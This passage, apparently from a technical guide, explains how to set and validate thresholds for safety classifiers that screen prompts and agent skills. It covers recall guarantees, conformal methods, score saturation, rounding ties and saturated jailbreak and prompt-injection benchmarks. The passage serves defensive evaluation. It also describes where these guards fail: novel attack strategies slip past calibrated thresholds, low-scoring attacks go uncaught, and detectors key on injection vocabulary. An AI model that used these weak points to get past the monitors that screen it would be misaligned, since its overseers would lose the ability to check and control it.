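If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. For a ratio of 10 it is 0.09, and for a ratio of 1,000 it is 0.001. *StateComp* (2026) proves the same rule for deciding when an AI agent can safely replace part of its history with a summary. It also shows that the threshold must change if one class was given extra weight in training. If a gate's developers weighted harmful examples ten times as heavily, the threshold for a ratio of 50 would be 10/60, or 0.17.

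The formula can be applied directly only to calibrated scores, which many gates lack. An operator without them can still minimise the total harm from errors by counting the errors at each threshold, as in the table, provided the counts reflect how common harmful prompts are in real traffic. The rule also assumes that all misses are equally harmful, so a gate that screens for both insults and weapons needs a separate threshold for each.

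Few operators can say how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and even *StateComp* set its thresholds on validation data instead of assuming a ratio. It is easier to start with how many false alarms higher recall would add. Moving from 80% to 98% recall adds about 22 false alarms for each extra harmful prompt caught at Gate B, and about 331 at Gate A. The operator then only has to judge whether a miss is worse than 22 false alarms, or 331, which may well be obvious. The answer also depends on whether the system blocks flagged prompts or rechecks them.

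### Why 0.5 has no special standing

Many guards flag a prompt when its score reaches 0.5. The cost rule gives this threshold only if the scores are calibrated and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. Neither condition is likely for a high-recall gate.

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested the default threshold of 0.5 on prompts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They varied the threshold for three models and measured precision, recall and F1. For two fine-tuned guards, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, so both scored lower at 0.5 than they could have. The third model, Gemma 3 27B, is a general language model that they instructed to classify prompts. Its results barely changed with the threshold, and it tended to flag too many prompts at any setting.

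A peak near 0.1 also indicates that the two guards' scores understate the probability of harm. By Lipton and colleagues' result, a calibrated classifier with its best threshold at 0.1 would have a best F1 of only 0.2. But flagging every prompt in the benchmark would already give an F1 above 0.5, because more than three-quarters of the prompts belong to subsets split roughly evenly between safe and harmful.

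The sweep does not establish 0.1 as a new default, because it maximised F1 on the benchmark itself, where harmful prompts are far more common than in most traffic. Requiring a minimum recall instead could give a different threshold on the same data. Other classifiers need higher thresholds. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) used Youden's index to obtain thresholds of 0.37, 0.48 and 0.80 for three toxicity classifiers on the same 200 test records.

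### How many harmful examples a recall claim needs

A threshold with 98% recall on the selection set may have higher or lower recall on new prompts, even if both come from the same source. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this problem in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and, for each dataset, set a threshold that kept the more serious type of error within 5% on that data. The true error rate exceeded 5% for about half of the thresholds. Cross-validation, a common precaution that here meant averaging over five parts of the data, didn't help.

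The rule targets the limit exactly, which leaves no margin for chance. To claim a given recall with confidence, an operator has to show that the observed result would be unlikely if the true recall were lower.

The calculation is easiest when the gate has a fixed threshold and catches every harmful prompt in a test. If its true recall is *r*, the chance of catching *n* independent harmful prompts in a row is *r* multiplied by itself *n* times. For a gate with a recall of 99% or less, this chance is at most 0.99ⁿ. To support the claim of at least 99% recall with 95% confidence, it must be no more than 5%:

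$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

The operator therefore needs 299 harmful prompts and no misses. For 98% recall, the number is 149, and for 99.9%, 2,995. In general, *n* prompts without a miss rule out miss rates above about 3/*n*. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to judge safety tests of language models and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

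Each miss increases the number of harmful test prompts needed to support a recall claim. Claiming 99% recall with 95% confidence takes 473 harmful prompts if the gate misses one, and 628 if it misses two. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which *ShiftGuard* (2026) applies to image classifiers, works for any number of misses. For *k* misses among *m* harmful prompts, the highest plausible miss rate is the 95% quantile of a Beta(*k* + 1, *m* − *k*) distribution. With five misses among 250 prompts, the observed recall is 98%, but the bound supports a claim of only 95.8%.

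These numbers are for independent examples. If a developer writes 30 harmful requests and rewords each of them ten times, the 300 prompts contain much less information than 300 separate requests, because a gate that misses one version will probably miss others. Collecting independent examples from real traffic is slow. If 0.5% of prompts are harmful, the developer would have to label about 60,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 299 harmful ones. Labelling only the flagged prompts would be much quicker, but it would find none of the harmful prompts that the gate missed.

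Measuring recall becomes impractical when it is very high. Kaur calculates that a test of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely to show no failures when the failure rate is 0.1% as when it is 0.05%. A test of that size could hardly distinguish a gate with 99.9% recall from one with 99.95%, although the first would miss twice as many attacks.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, measured how much a statistical margin helps in practice. They limited the share of harmful or otherwise important items among those a classifier passed or discarded, and compared on six datasets three ways of setting the threshold. The naive rule set the threshold equal to the limit, which is safe only if scores are calibrated. The empirical rule used the observed error rate on a selection set to choose the threshold. The third rule, Learn Then Test, went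 through a fixed list of candidate thresholds and tested whether each one's low error could be due to luck. It stopped at the first candidate that failed and returned the highest threshold that had passed.

| Rule | Settings with a measurable result | Exceeded the limit on test data | Average excess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points |
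| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points |

The empirical rule failed about as often as Tong and colleagues' simulation would suggest, though usually by a small amount. The naive rule failed slightly less often but could fail by far more, with one result 73 percentage points over its limit. Learn Then Test did much better, partly because it often returned no threshold. It certified none in 129 of the 282 combinations of classifier, dataset and limit, and at the strictest limit, 5%, it certified one in only 10 of 47 combinations. When no threshold is certified, Messoudi and Mansar would block every prompt.

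A limit on the share of passed prompts that are harmful would be a bad choice for most gates, because where harm is rare, that share is low even without a gate. In the worked example, 0.5% of prompts are harmful, so a gate that passed everything would meet a 5% limit with a recall of zero. An operator can instead run the same kind of test on the miss rate, the share of harmful prompts that the gate passes.

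A safety margin also creates extra work, even when it succeeds. In *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026) studied cascades that filter documents with a fast classifier and a slower large language model. Thresholds based on measured error alone were too optimistic where labels were scarce, while existing corrections added a margin everywhere and sent too many documents to the language model. Kim and colleagues added a margin only where labels were scarce. Their complete method, which also used a better classifier, was 1.6 to 2.0 times as fast as the best earlier one and met a 90% accuracy target on 95% of queries. A gate's operator can similarly reduce the margin by labelling more harmful prompts, especially ones with low scores.

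### The conformal recall floor

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn scores into guarantees without assuming how the scores are distributed. For a recall floor the procedure is short. Take *n* harmful prompts that played no part in training the gate, and let α be the highest acceptable miss rate. Calculate

$$k = \lfloor \alpha (n+1) \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest of the *n* scores. With 499 harmful prompts and α = 0.02, *k* is 10. The gate flags everything that scores at or above the tenth lowest score, so it misses nine of the 499.

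The proof assumes that the next harmful prompt is interchangeable with the 499 old ones, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses the new prompt only if the prompt scores below the tenth lowest old score, which puts it in one of the ten lowest places. The chance of this is 10/500, or 2%, and ties can only reduce it.

The threshold is almost the same as the one from the plain recall floor, and with large samples the two differ by at most one example. The main gain is knowing precisely what the threshold guarantees. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the guarantee is an average over both the new case and the data used to set the threshold. If many operators each collected 499 harmful prompts and followed the procedure, their average miss rate would be at most 2%. But with continuous scores, about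 46% of the operators would have a true miss rate above 2%, and one in 20 would have one above 3.1%.

An operator who wants 95% confidence that their own threshold meets the target miss rate can use Tong and colleagues' method, which also picks the threshold from the ranked scores, but at a lower rank. With 499 harmful prompts and a 2% target, it picks the fifth lowest score instead of the tenth. It needs at least 149 harmful prompts to set a threshold for that target, compared with 49 for the conformal method.

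If *k* is 0, the conformal rule gives no usable threshold and the gate must flag everything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that flagging everything trivially satisfies their guarantee. They tested the guarantee on six sets of conversations, with up to seven classifiers and both with and without the model's latest reply, and found no violations. In one configuration they also set thresholds with only 15, 30, 45 or 60 attack conversations, and the guarantee still held. But with 15 conversations, any recall floor above 93.75% forces the system to stop every conversation at the start, so the guarantee is less useful when the operator wants very high recall.

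The proof assumes that the old and new prompts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability, as when all are independent draws from one source. Zhang and colleagues point out that the conversations must be exchangeable but the turns within them need not be, so an attacker can adapt during a conversation without violating the assumption. The assumption fails if attackers adopt methods that were absent when the operator set the threshold. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold with some attack strategies and tested it on others, recall stayed above the floor in most cases but not all.

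The basic rule counts every miss equally. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends it to any bounded loss that never increases as the rule becomes more cautious. An operator could assign a loss of 1 to a missed request for detailed weapons instructions and 0.1 to a missed mild insult, then limit the average loss. That average could stay within the limit despite a few severe misses if the classifier caught most of the mild prompts, so setting a minimum recall for each type of harm seems safer.

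### The lowest harmful score as a threshold

An apparently safer rule is to set the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful prompt, so that none of them is missed. Kezins and colleagues call this the pessimistic threshold. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, set thresholds on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records, and compared the rule with Youden's index. They then examined the scores of 10,000 harmful records from the same source, ToxiGen.

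| Classifier | Youden threshold | Harmful caught / harmless flagged, of 100 each | Lowest-score threshold | Harmful caught / harmless flagged, of 100 each | Lowest score among 10,000 harmful records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 / 6 | 0.13 | 100 / 59 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 / 25 | 0.15 | 100 / 83 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 100 / 3 | 0.80 | 100 / 3 | 0.003 |

All three classifiers have perfect recall in the fifth column only because the rule guarantees it. In the larger collection, each scored at least one harmful record far below its threshold. Kezins and colleagues present these records as evidence of real safety holes, and a gate with these thresholds would miss them.

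The result was nevertheless predictable. The rule is the conformal procedure with *k* = 1, so with 100 harmful records the average miss rate is 1/101, or about 1%. If the 100 were a random sample of the 10,000, there was a 99% chance that at least one of the other 9,900 records would score below the threshold, and the expected number of misses was about 98. Perfect recall on 100 records supports a claim of about 97% recall with 95% confidence, but no finite number of examples can support a claim of 100%.

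Kezins and colleagues also estimated coverage by fitting a smooth statistical model to the classifiers' internal representations of harmful text. By this estimate, BERT had 100% coverage at the threshold of 0.13, although it scored a known harmful record at 0.070, below the threshold. The estimate describes the fitted model, which evidently leaves out some real harmful text.

Setting the threshold at the lowest score of any harmful prompt also causes more false alarms as the sample grows. A quantile stabilises with more data, but the lowest score can only fall. With all 10,000 records, GPT-2's threshold would drop from 0.15 to 0.002, and at 0.15 it was already flagging 83% of the harmless records. A single labelling error can have the same effect: if someone labels a recipe as harmful and the gate scores it 0.001, the threshold falls to 0.001 and the gate flags nearly everything. A recall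 floor of 99% or 99.5% with a large sample is a weaker target than "no misses", but the operator can state what it achieves and keep false alarms under control.

### Separate data for choosing and testing

Every rule in this section fits the threshold to the selection set, so results on that set are too favourable. The 100% recall in the table above is an extreme example. The Llama classifier's 98.5% accuracy is a milder one, since Kezins and colleagues measured it on the same 200 records they used to set its threshold.

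An operator needs one collection of labelled prompts for training the classifier, a second for setting the threshold, and a third for measuring recall and the false-positive rate. Messoudi and Mansar divided each of their datasets this way. Sarmah and colleagues recommend starting from the stakeholders' tolerance for each kind of error, then setting the threshold on one part of the data and checking it on another. Reworded versions of a prompt belong in the same collection, because a test prompt that closely resembles one used to set the threshold is not really new data.

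The second collection must be separate from the first because classifiers often give their own training examples unusually extreme scores. If a harmful prompt scored 0.99 only because the classifier was trained on it, a threshold based on such prompts would be too high for new ones. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires that developers not fine-tune the classifier on the conversations used to set the threshold, though they can fine-tune it as much as they like on others.

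The conformal rule and Tong and colleagues' method don't strictly need the third collection, because their proofs account for choosing the threshold on the second. A test on the third can still help find mislabelled data, programming errors and departures from the proofs' assumptions. It is also the simplest way to get an unbiased estimate of the false-positive rate, which a recall guarantee doesn't cover.

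Trying many gates or rules on the selection set and keeping the best also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If an operator tests 20 candidates, each with a 5% chance of passing when it shouldn't, the chance that at least one wrongly passes could be as high as 64% if the tests are independent. *ShiftGuard* lists every combination of method, threshold and sample size in advance and tightens each bound so that all the bounds hold at once with 95% confidence. The operator can then pick the most useful candidate without invalidating its bound. *Learn Then Test* avoids a similar correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure.

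Suppose the gate catches only 290 of 299 harmful test prompts, and the operator lowers the threshold until it catches all of them. The new result is not an independent measure of recall, because the operator used those prompts to choose the threshold. Measuring the new threshold's recall requires another 299 harmful prompts that nobody has used.

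## How can one tell that scores or a benchmark are saturated?

People use "saturated" to describe three separate problems, each with its own test. The first is a gate that responds too abruptly to its threshold. Lowering the threshold should raise recall gradually and add some false alarms, but with some gates nothing changes until the threshold reaches a particular value, and then the gate flags almost everything. The second is a gate that flags nearly every prompt at any useful setting. The third is a test set on which every decent classifier scores 0.99.

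| Condition | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Score saturation | Scores crowd at 0 or 1, or on a few values | Count distinct scores and look for large ties near the threshold |
| Flag-everything behaviour | Recall is high because the gate flags nearly every prompt | Compare recall with the flag rate, especially on harmless prompts |
| Benchmark saturation | All good classifiers score near the maximum | Run a word-count classifier on the same test and compare FPRs at the required recall |

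A guard that outputs only two distinct scores has score saturation even if it makes no mistakes. A gate with thousands of distinct scores can still flag everything if its threshold is too low. Llama Guard 3 flagged nearly everything when it was run without the response text but kept the threshold chosen with that text. Benchmark saturation is a property of the test, so a gate can do very well on a saturated benchmark and badly in deployment.

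### Six checks on a gate's scores

In a hypothetical example of what the checks can find, a selection set has 500 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts, and the gate gives most of them a score of exactly 0 or 1.

| Score | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Recall at the lowest threshold in this row | FPR at that threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 430 | 200 | 86% | 2% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 30 | 300 | 92% | 5% |
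| 0 | 40 | 9,500 | 100% | 100% |

1. Count the distinct scores and the ties. Ties matter most where the operator needs the threshold to be. Here 40 harmful prompts share the score 0, so any higher threshold limits recall to 92%, and a threshold of 0 flags everything. At the other end, 200 harmless prompts share the score 1. An operator with a 1% false-positive budget can't flag that group, so recall would be zero, although the gate catches 86% of harmful prompts at an FPR of 2%. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, ran into ties of this kind while training a classifier for agent skills. These are instruction files that AI agents load, so the classifier does not screen user prompts. The team replaced five training runs because their validation scores tied at the threshold for 99% recall.

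2. Plot the scores of both classes on a logit scale. The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), which spreads out the two ends. Scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 become 4.6 and 9.2, though they would share a bar in an ordinary histogram. For scores based on the "unsafe" and "safe" tokens, the logit is simply the difference between the two raw logits. It is best to plot that difference directly, because a score already rounded to 1 has no finite logit. Statistics on untransformed scores can also mislead. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes toxicity classifiers whose scores crowd near the upper limit and make extreme values look more common than they are.

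3. Sweep the threshold and plot recall and FPR together. If both stay flat, the threshold has no effect over that range. Gemma 3 27B behaved much like this in the threshold sweep by Tasawong and colleagues. A flat recall curve alone is not a fault, however. The recall of the *SkillScreen* classifier stayed above 93% at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99, while its FPR fell from 19–30% to 0.2–2.7%, depending on the training run. Its thresholds for 99% recall lay between 0.008 and 0.018, so a sweep in steps of 0.05 would have skipped them. The steps should therefore be even on the logit scale.

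4. Compare AUPRC with its chance level, the prevalence. The invented gate has an AUPRC of about 0.62 at a prevalence of 4.8%, so it passes this check despite its ties. The check is better at exposing classifiers that have learned nothing. One untrained model in the *SkillScreen* experiments had an average precision of 0.76, which sounds respectable, but 77% of the test skills were malicious.

5. Compare recall with the overall flag rate. A gate that flags prompts at random has the same recall as its flag rate. More generally, recall divided by the flag rate equals precision divided by prevalence. In the worked example, that ratio is about 18. When most of the test is harmful, even a perfect gate has a high flag rate, so the FPR is more revealing.

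6. Train a word-count classifier on the same data. The usual version, TF-IDF, counts words and short phrases, gives less weight to those that are common everywhere, and passes the results to a simple linear classifier. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* treats it as a lower bound on how much of an attack the wording alone reveals. If it comes close to the guard, the test gives little evidence that the guard can do more than recognise vocabulary.

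A failed training run in *SkillScreen* shows why an operator needs more than one of these checks. In that run, a rival encoder, ModernBERT-large, reached an average precision of 0.94, against a chance level of 0.77. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 99.9% of malicious skills but also flagged 98.4% of harmless ones. Its F1 was still about 0.87, because harmless skills made up less than a quarter of the test set. Setting the threshold for 99% recall on validation data lowered the FPR on the test set only to 95.8%. The encoder ranked malicious skills above harmless ones better than chance, but not well enough to be useful at high recall.

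### Ties that come from rounding

Some ties disappear when the developer looks at the raw logits. Softmax maps all large logit differences to probabilities just below 1, where limited numerical precision can round different values to the same number. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is about 0.9961, so any probability above the halfway point, about 0.9980, rounds to 1.

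If the "unsafe" logit leads the "safe" logit by 7 for one prompt and by 9 for another, their scores should be 0.9991 and 0.9999, but in bfloat16 both are 1. The raw logits still put the prompts in the right order. If the software calculates the probability accurately and then rounds it, the score becomes exactly 1 when the "unsafe" logit leads by the following amounts.

| Number format | Significant binary digits | Lead at which the score rounds to 1 |
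|---|---:|---:|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 6.2 |
| 16-bit floating point | 11 | 8.3 |
| 32-bit floating point | 24 | 17.3 |
| 64-bit floating point | 53 | 37.4 |

Floating-point formats have much finer steps near 0, so very low scores mostly keep their order. This kind of rounding therefore affects a high-recall gate with a low threshold less, unless the software calculates the score as one minus the probability of "safe". With that subtraction in bfloat16, every prompt with a "safe" lead above 6.2 would score exactly 0, and the lowest scores would rise in steps of about 0.004, so an operator who needs a threshold of 0.01 would have very few values to choose from. *TWGuard* subtracts in this way whenever the model labels a prompt safe.

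*Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such ties can matter in models that rank documents by relevance, which use the same softmax and sigmoid functions as many gates. On one test, Qwen3-Reranker scored 75.0 out of 100 in bfloat16, and a rival scored 74.5. But the software had left tied documents in file order, and relevant documents tended to come first in the file. Averaged over all possible orders of the tied documents, Qwen3-Reranker scored 68.4 and the rival 74.2. Qwen3-Reranker's score could vary by 25.6 points depending on that order.

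Converting the logits to 32 bits just before the softmax cut the possible variation from 25.6 points to 1.1. The change usually takes one line of code and leaves the rest of the model in bfloat16. Qwen3-Reranker's score settled at about 73.4, still below its rival's. Some ties remained, presumably because the model had already rounded the logits. Even 32 bits may be too few for a very confident classifier. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) warns that softmax scores from high logits can still round to 1 and lose their ranking, and recommends converting to 64 bits or dividing the logits by a constant first.

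More precise arithmetic can't separate prompts to which the model gave the same logit. If the 40 harmful prompts at 0 in the invented example have logits spread between −8 and −12, and most harmless prompts are below −12, the operator can recover nearly all of the 40 with a threshold on the raw logits. If their logits overlap with those of the harmless prompts, the gate needs a better classifier.

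### How reasoning makes mistakes more confident

Some guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps when the false-positive rate must be very low. They gave language models the same safety tests with reasoning and with an immediate verdict, and in both modes the score was the normalised probability of the "unsafe" token. They used nine safety test sets, four of prompts and five of responses, and six more sets that tested whether an answer agreed with supplied documents.

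Reasoning usually improved accuracy, by up to 11.1 points in the fine-tuned models, but it lowered recall at strict thresholds. With reasoning, a Llama 3 8B model that the team fine-tuned for safety caught 76.9% of harmful examples at the default threshold, with a false positive rate of 15.3%. When the team raised the threshold to limit the false positive rate to 1%, recall fell to 13.8%. The same model caught 40.0% at that limit without reasoning.

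Recall fell far more abruptly on some sets. On responses from XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe requests with similar wording, the reasoning model caught 97.4% of harmful examples at an FPR of 17.9%, but only 2.6% at an FPR of 5% and none at 1%. Many harmless examples scored as high as the harmful ones, so almost any threshold that excluded the harmless examples also excluded the harmful ones.

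To see how this happens, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and asked for a verdict. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned towards the wrong answer. The average over many false alarms also rose steadily towards certainty, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because false alarms by definition finish with scores above 0.5. Better evidence comes from plots of all the examples on a logit scale, which show that QwQ-32B gave extreme scores to more of both the safe and the unsafe examples when it reasoned.

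Reasoning can reduce the number of false alarms and still make the remaining ones harder to remove. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe examples without reasoning. Reasoning corrected 705 of them and added 63 new mistakes, leaving 453. This helps an operator who uses the default threshold, but one with a 1% limit on false alarms has to raise the threshold, which does little to remove false alarms that score 0.99.

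Averaging the scores with and without reasoning recovered much of the loss. On CovidQA, one of the document sets, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% FPR was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. The average can separate examples that get similar scores with reasoning. For example, two prompts that both score 1 with reasoning, but 0.9 and 0.4 without it, average 0.95 and 0.70. The gain was less consistent on the safety sets. Averaging gave the best recall at a 1% FPR for three of five models without safety fine-tuning, but slightly lower recall than scoring without reasoning for the other two. Averaging also requires running the model both ways, so it doesn't avoid the extra compute that reasoning needs.

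These results apply most directly to gates that block outright. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the gap had closed by an FPR of 15%, where recall was 78.1% in both modes, and the published comparisons don't report the FPR at 98% recall. A high-recall gate could have the opposite problem, because if reasoning pushes a harmful prompt's score down to 0.001, it is hard to catch that prompt by lowering the threshold. An operator would need to measure this separately.

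### A guard with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found an even more extreme case in GuardReasoner-VL, a guard model that reasons about text and images and gave 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. When Na limited the FPR to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na ran all the experiments in bfloat16, so rounding may have contributed to the pile-up. Plotting the raw logits would show by how much.

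Averaging the verdicts from several runs of the reasoning would do little to make the scores finer. When Na repeated the reasoning five times for each text, only 2.5% of verdicts changed, so most averages would still be 0 or 1. The length of the reasoning was also almost unrelated to whether the verdict was correct.

Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, processes the request, the response and any image in a single pass and produces one probability. It was designed to check responses, although Na also tested it on prompts. Its final layer compares the input with a few learned examples of safe and harmful content, using a formula that keeps the logit between −10 and 10. Na suggests that this lets the score take intermediate values, but did not compare ResponseGuard with a version that lacks this design.

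ResponseGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which fell to 1.5% after its scores were rescaled. To calculate ECE, a developer groups scores into bins and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, giving fuller bins more weight. ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds per verdict, compared with about ten seconds for the reasoning guard, and its F1 on responses was slightly higher, at 77.3 against 76.6. On prompts, the reasoning guard had the higher F1, at 78.7 against 75.9, mainly because of prompts with images. Na reports recall at a 1% FPR only for the reasoning guard, so the size of ResponseGuard's advantage at that limit is unknown.

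Intermediate scores let a system refer difficult cases to a second check. When ResponseGuard referred the half of cases it was least sure about, the error rate fell from 17.2% on all cases to 5.5% on the rest. About 84% of all the errors were therefore in the referred half. The error rate fell from 15.3% to 4.1% for text and from 20.1% to 8.4% for images. A guard with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1 cannot choose which half to refer in this way.

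A high-recall operator should read the result cautiously, because referring half of all traffic would mean 50,000 checks a day in the worked example, compared with 5,465 for the gate in that example. The 5.5% also combines misses and false alarms. Any harmful case that ResponseGuard confidently classifies as safe is not referred, as happened with the attacks that GuardChain's first classifier passed.

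### Probabilities that a model writes down

Scores also often saturate when a language model is asked to state its confidence as a number. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small model that answered 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a supplied passage, and got 81% right. The goal was a score for deciding which answers to accept automatically and which to send to a person. This gate uses a threshold as a prompt classifier does, but it runs after the model answers and predicts correctness instead of harm.

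The model's scores took only eight distinct values when it rated its own answer as it wrote it, and 13 when it judged the answer in a separate call. With eight values for 10,705 answers, at least one value must cover 1,339 answers or more, so moving the threshold past that value changes at least an eighth of all decisions.

Alves and Vermeersch compared these scores with a small classifier they trained on the model's internal numbers. They then looked for the threshold that would automate the most answers while keeping 95% of the automated answers correct.

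| Scoring method | Distinct scores | ECE | Answers automated at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Model rates its own answer | 8 | 0.07 | 0.0% |
| Model judges the answer in a second call | 13 | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| LAYA, without extra training | Continuous range | 0.07 | 0.2% |
| Classifier on internal numbers | Continuous range | 0.22 | 62.1% |

The classifier that automated by far the most answers also had the worst expected calibration error (ECE) in the table. A method that scored every answer 0.81 would have an ECE of zero, because 81% of the answers were correct, but no threshold could separate good answers from bad ones. A low ECE therefore does not rule out score saturation. Counting distinct scores is not enough either. LAYA, the encoder from the earlier comparison of prompt and interaction labels, produced scores across a continuous range, but too many wrong answers were near the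 top.

Larger models have the same problem. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 for the probability that an agent skill was malicious. Over 1,947 skills, the probabilities took between 13 and 60 distinct values, depending on the model and the instructions. Because the scores were saturated, the first threshold that reached 99% recall flagged between 87% and 100% of harmless skills. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the first threshold to reach 95.6% recall also reached 99%, and flagged 92.6% of harmless skills.

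These judges could still be useful at other settings. At a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.5 caught 72.1% of malicious skills and flagged only 0.7% of harmless ones, which might suit an operator who blocks outright. Chegini and colleagues also found problems at low false-positive rates. QwQ-32B's stated confidence ranked examples similarly to its token probabilities (average rank correlation above 0.8), yet it gave zero recall at a 1% FPR on several test sets. Token probabilities are usually the better choice where a service provides them. Asking the model several times and averaging its answers may also give finer scores, but it costs more.

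### A benchmark on which word counts score 0.993

Work on agent skills also shows what a saturated benchmark can hide. Huang and colleagues trained *SkillScreen*, a classifier with about two billion parameters, on 6,814 skills and tested it on 1,947 others, including 1,500 malicious ones from attack families absent from the training data. They compared it with ModernBERT-large and a support vector machine (SVM), a simple linear classifier that used TF-IDF counts of single words and word pairs.

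| Classifier | Average precision | AUROC | FPR at 95.6% recall | FPR at 99% recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *SkillScreen* | 0.998 | 0.992 | 2.0–4.0% | 22.6% |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.997 | 0.990 | 2.2–3.8% | 30.4% |
| Word-based SVM | 0.993 | 0.977 | 13.6% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.983 | 0.950 | 34.7% | 91.1% |

The word-based SVM's average precision is only 0.005 below that of *SkillScreen*, but at 99% recall it flags twice as many harmless skills. If these rates held for 100,000 items a day, 500 of them malicious, the SVM would raise about 45,400 false alarms and *SkillScreen* about 22,500. Average precision barely reflects this difference because it depends mostly on the top of the ranking and 77% of the test skills are malicious.

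The FPR at 99% recall is still uncertain, even though average precision suggests the benchmark is mature. With 1,500 malicious skills, 99% recall allows 15 misses, so a few low-scoring malicious skills determine the threshold. The 95% interval for the FPR gap is 6.8 to 39.8 percentage points between *SkillScreen* and the SVM, and −3.4 to 22.1 between *SkillScreen* and ModernBERT-large, so this test does not clearly separate *SkillScreen* from ModernBERT-large. The table also uses thresholds chosen on the test data. With thresholds fixed on validation data, *SkillScreen* reached 98.7–99.1% recall at an FPR of 20–24%, and the SVM reached 99.3% recall at an FPR of 60.6%.

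Doubtful labels can add to the false alarms needed to reach high recall. All five training runs of *SkillScreen* missed the same 42 malicious skills at a threshold of 0.5. Several of these contained no malicious text, and their labels may have been based on accompanying code that the classifier never received. To reach 99% recall, each run had to flag at least 27 of the 42. Some of the false alarms at that recall may therefore result from setting the threshold low enough to catch skills that look harmless in the text the classifier receives. Before accepting those false alarms, an operator should read the lowest-scoring examples labeled harmful and check their labels.

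High scores from simple word counts are common in other safety tests. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier, which uses weighted word counts, reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on datasets for detecting toxicity and jailbreaks. On sentiment classification, where phrases such as "not bad" matter, it reached 0.83, while a classifier using a language model's internal activations reached 0.97. The TF-IDF classifier's AUROC for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000, so a developer who trains it on too little data could wrongly conclude that the benchmark is hard.

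One near-perfect score is not enough to show that a benchmark is saturated. *GuardNet* (Forough, Maheri and Haddadi, 2025) reports an F1 of 99.8% on a set of machine-generated jailbreak prompts, compared with 66.4% for the best earlier defence it tested. The set clearly separated those classifiers, but it can measure almost no improvement over GuardNet. Testing a classifier that uses only word counts would show whether the prompts share an easily recognised style.

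### Shortcuts and matched pairs

A developer can also look up which words a word-count classifier relies on. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting prompt injections, did this for a TF-IDF classifier. Apart from very common words, those that counted most towards "injection" included "disregard", "guidelines", "system", "hidden" and "tool". People who write about security use the same words. The classifier gave a score of 0.717 to a request to explain why a phrase about disregarding the system prompt is risky, and 0.850 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks. Two fine-tuned encoders in the benchmark also flagged too many harmless prompts, though it is harder to find out why.

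Sometimes a classifier can identify attacks by words that have nothing to do with harm. On *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in PDF files, a text-only TF-IDF classifier scored perfectly on held-out files by every measure. Its most influential features included leftovers from the process that generated the attacks, so it might miss a real attack that lacked them.

The benchmark's developers therefore built a harder test, in which each of 973 PDFs with an injection had a harmless partner made to resemble it. Their main detector, which does not rely on the leftovers, scored the injected file higher in all 973 pairs. But at its threshold it classified only 95.9% of the 1,946 files correctly, which is about 80 errors. Scores varied so much between pairs that no single threshold could classify every file correctly. A gate scores one prompt at a time, without a harmless partner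 for comparison, so the 95.9% is the more relevant figure.

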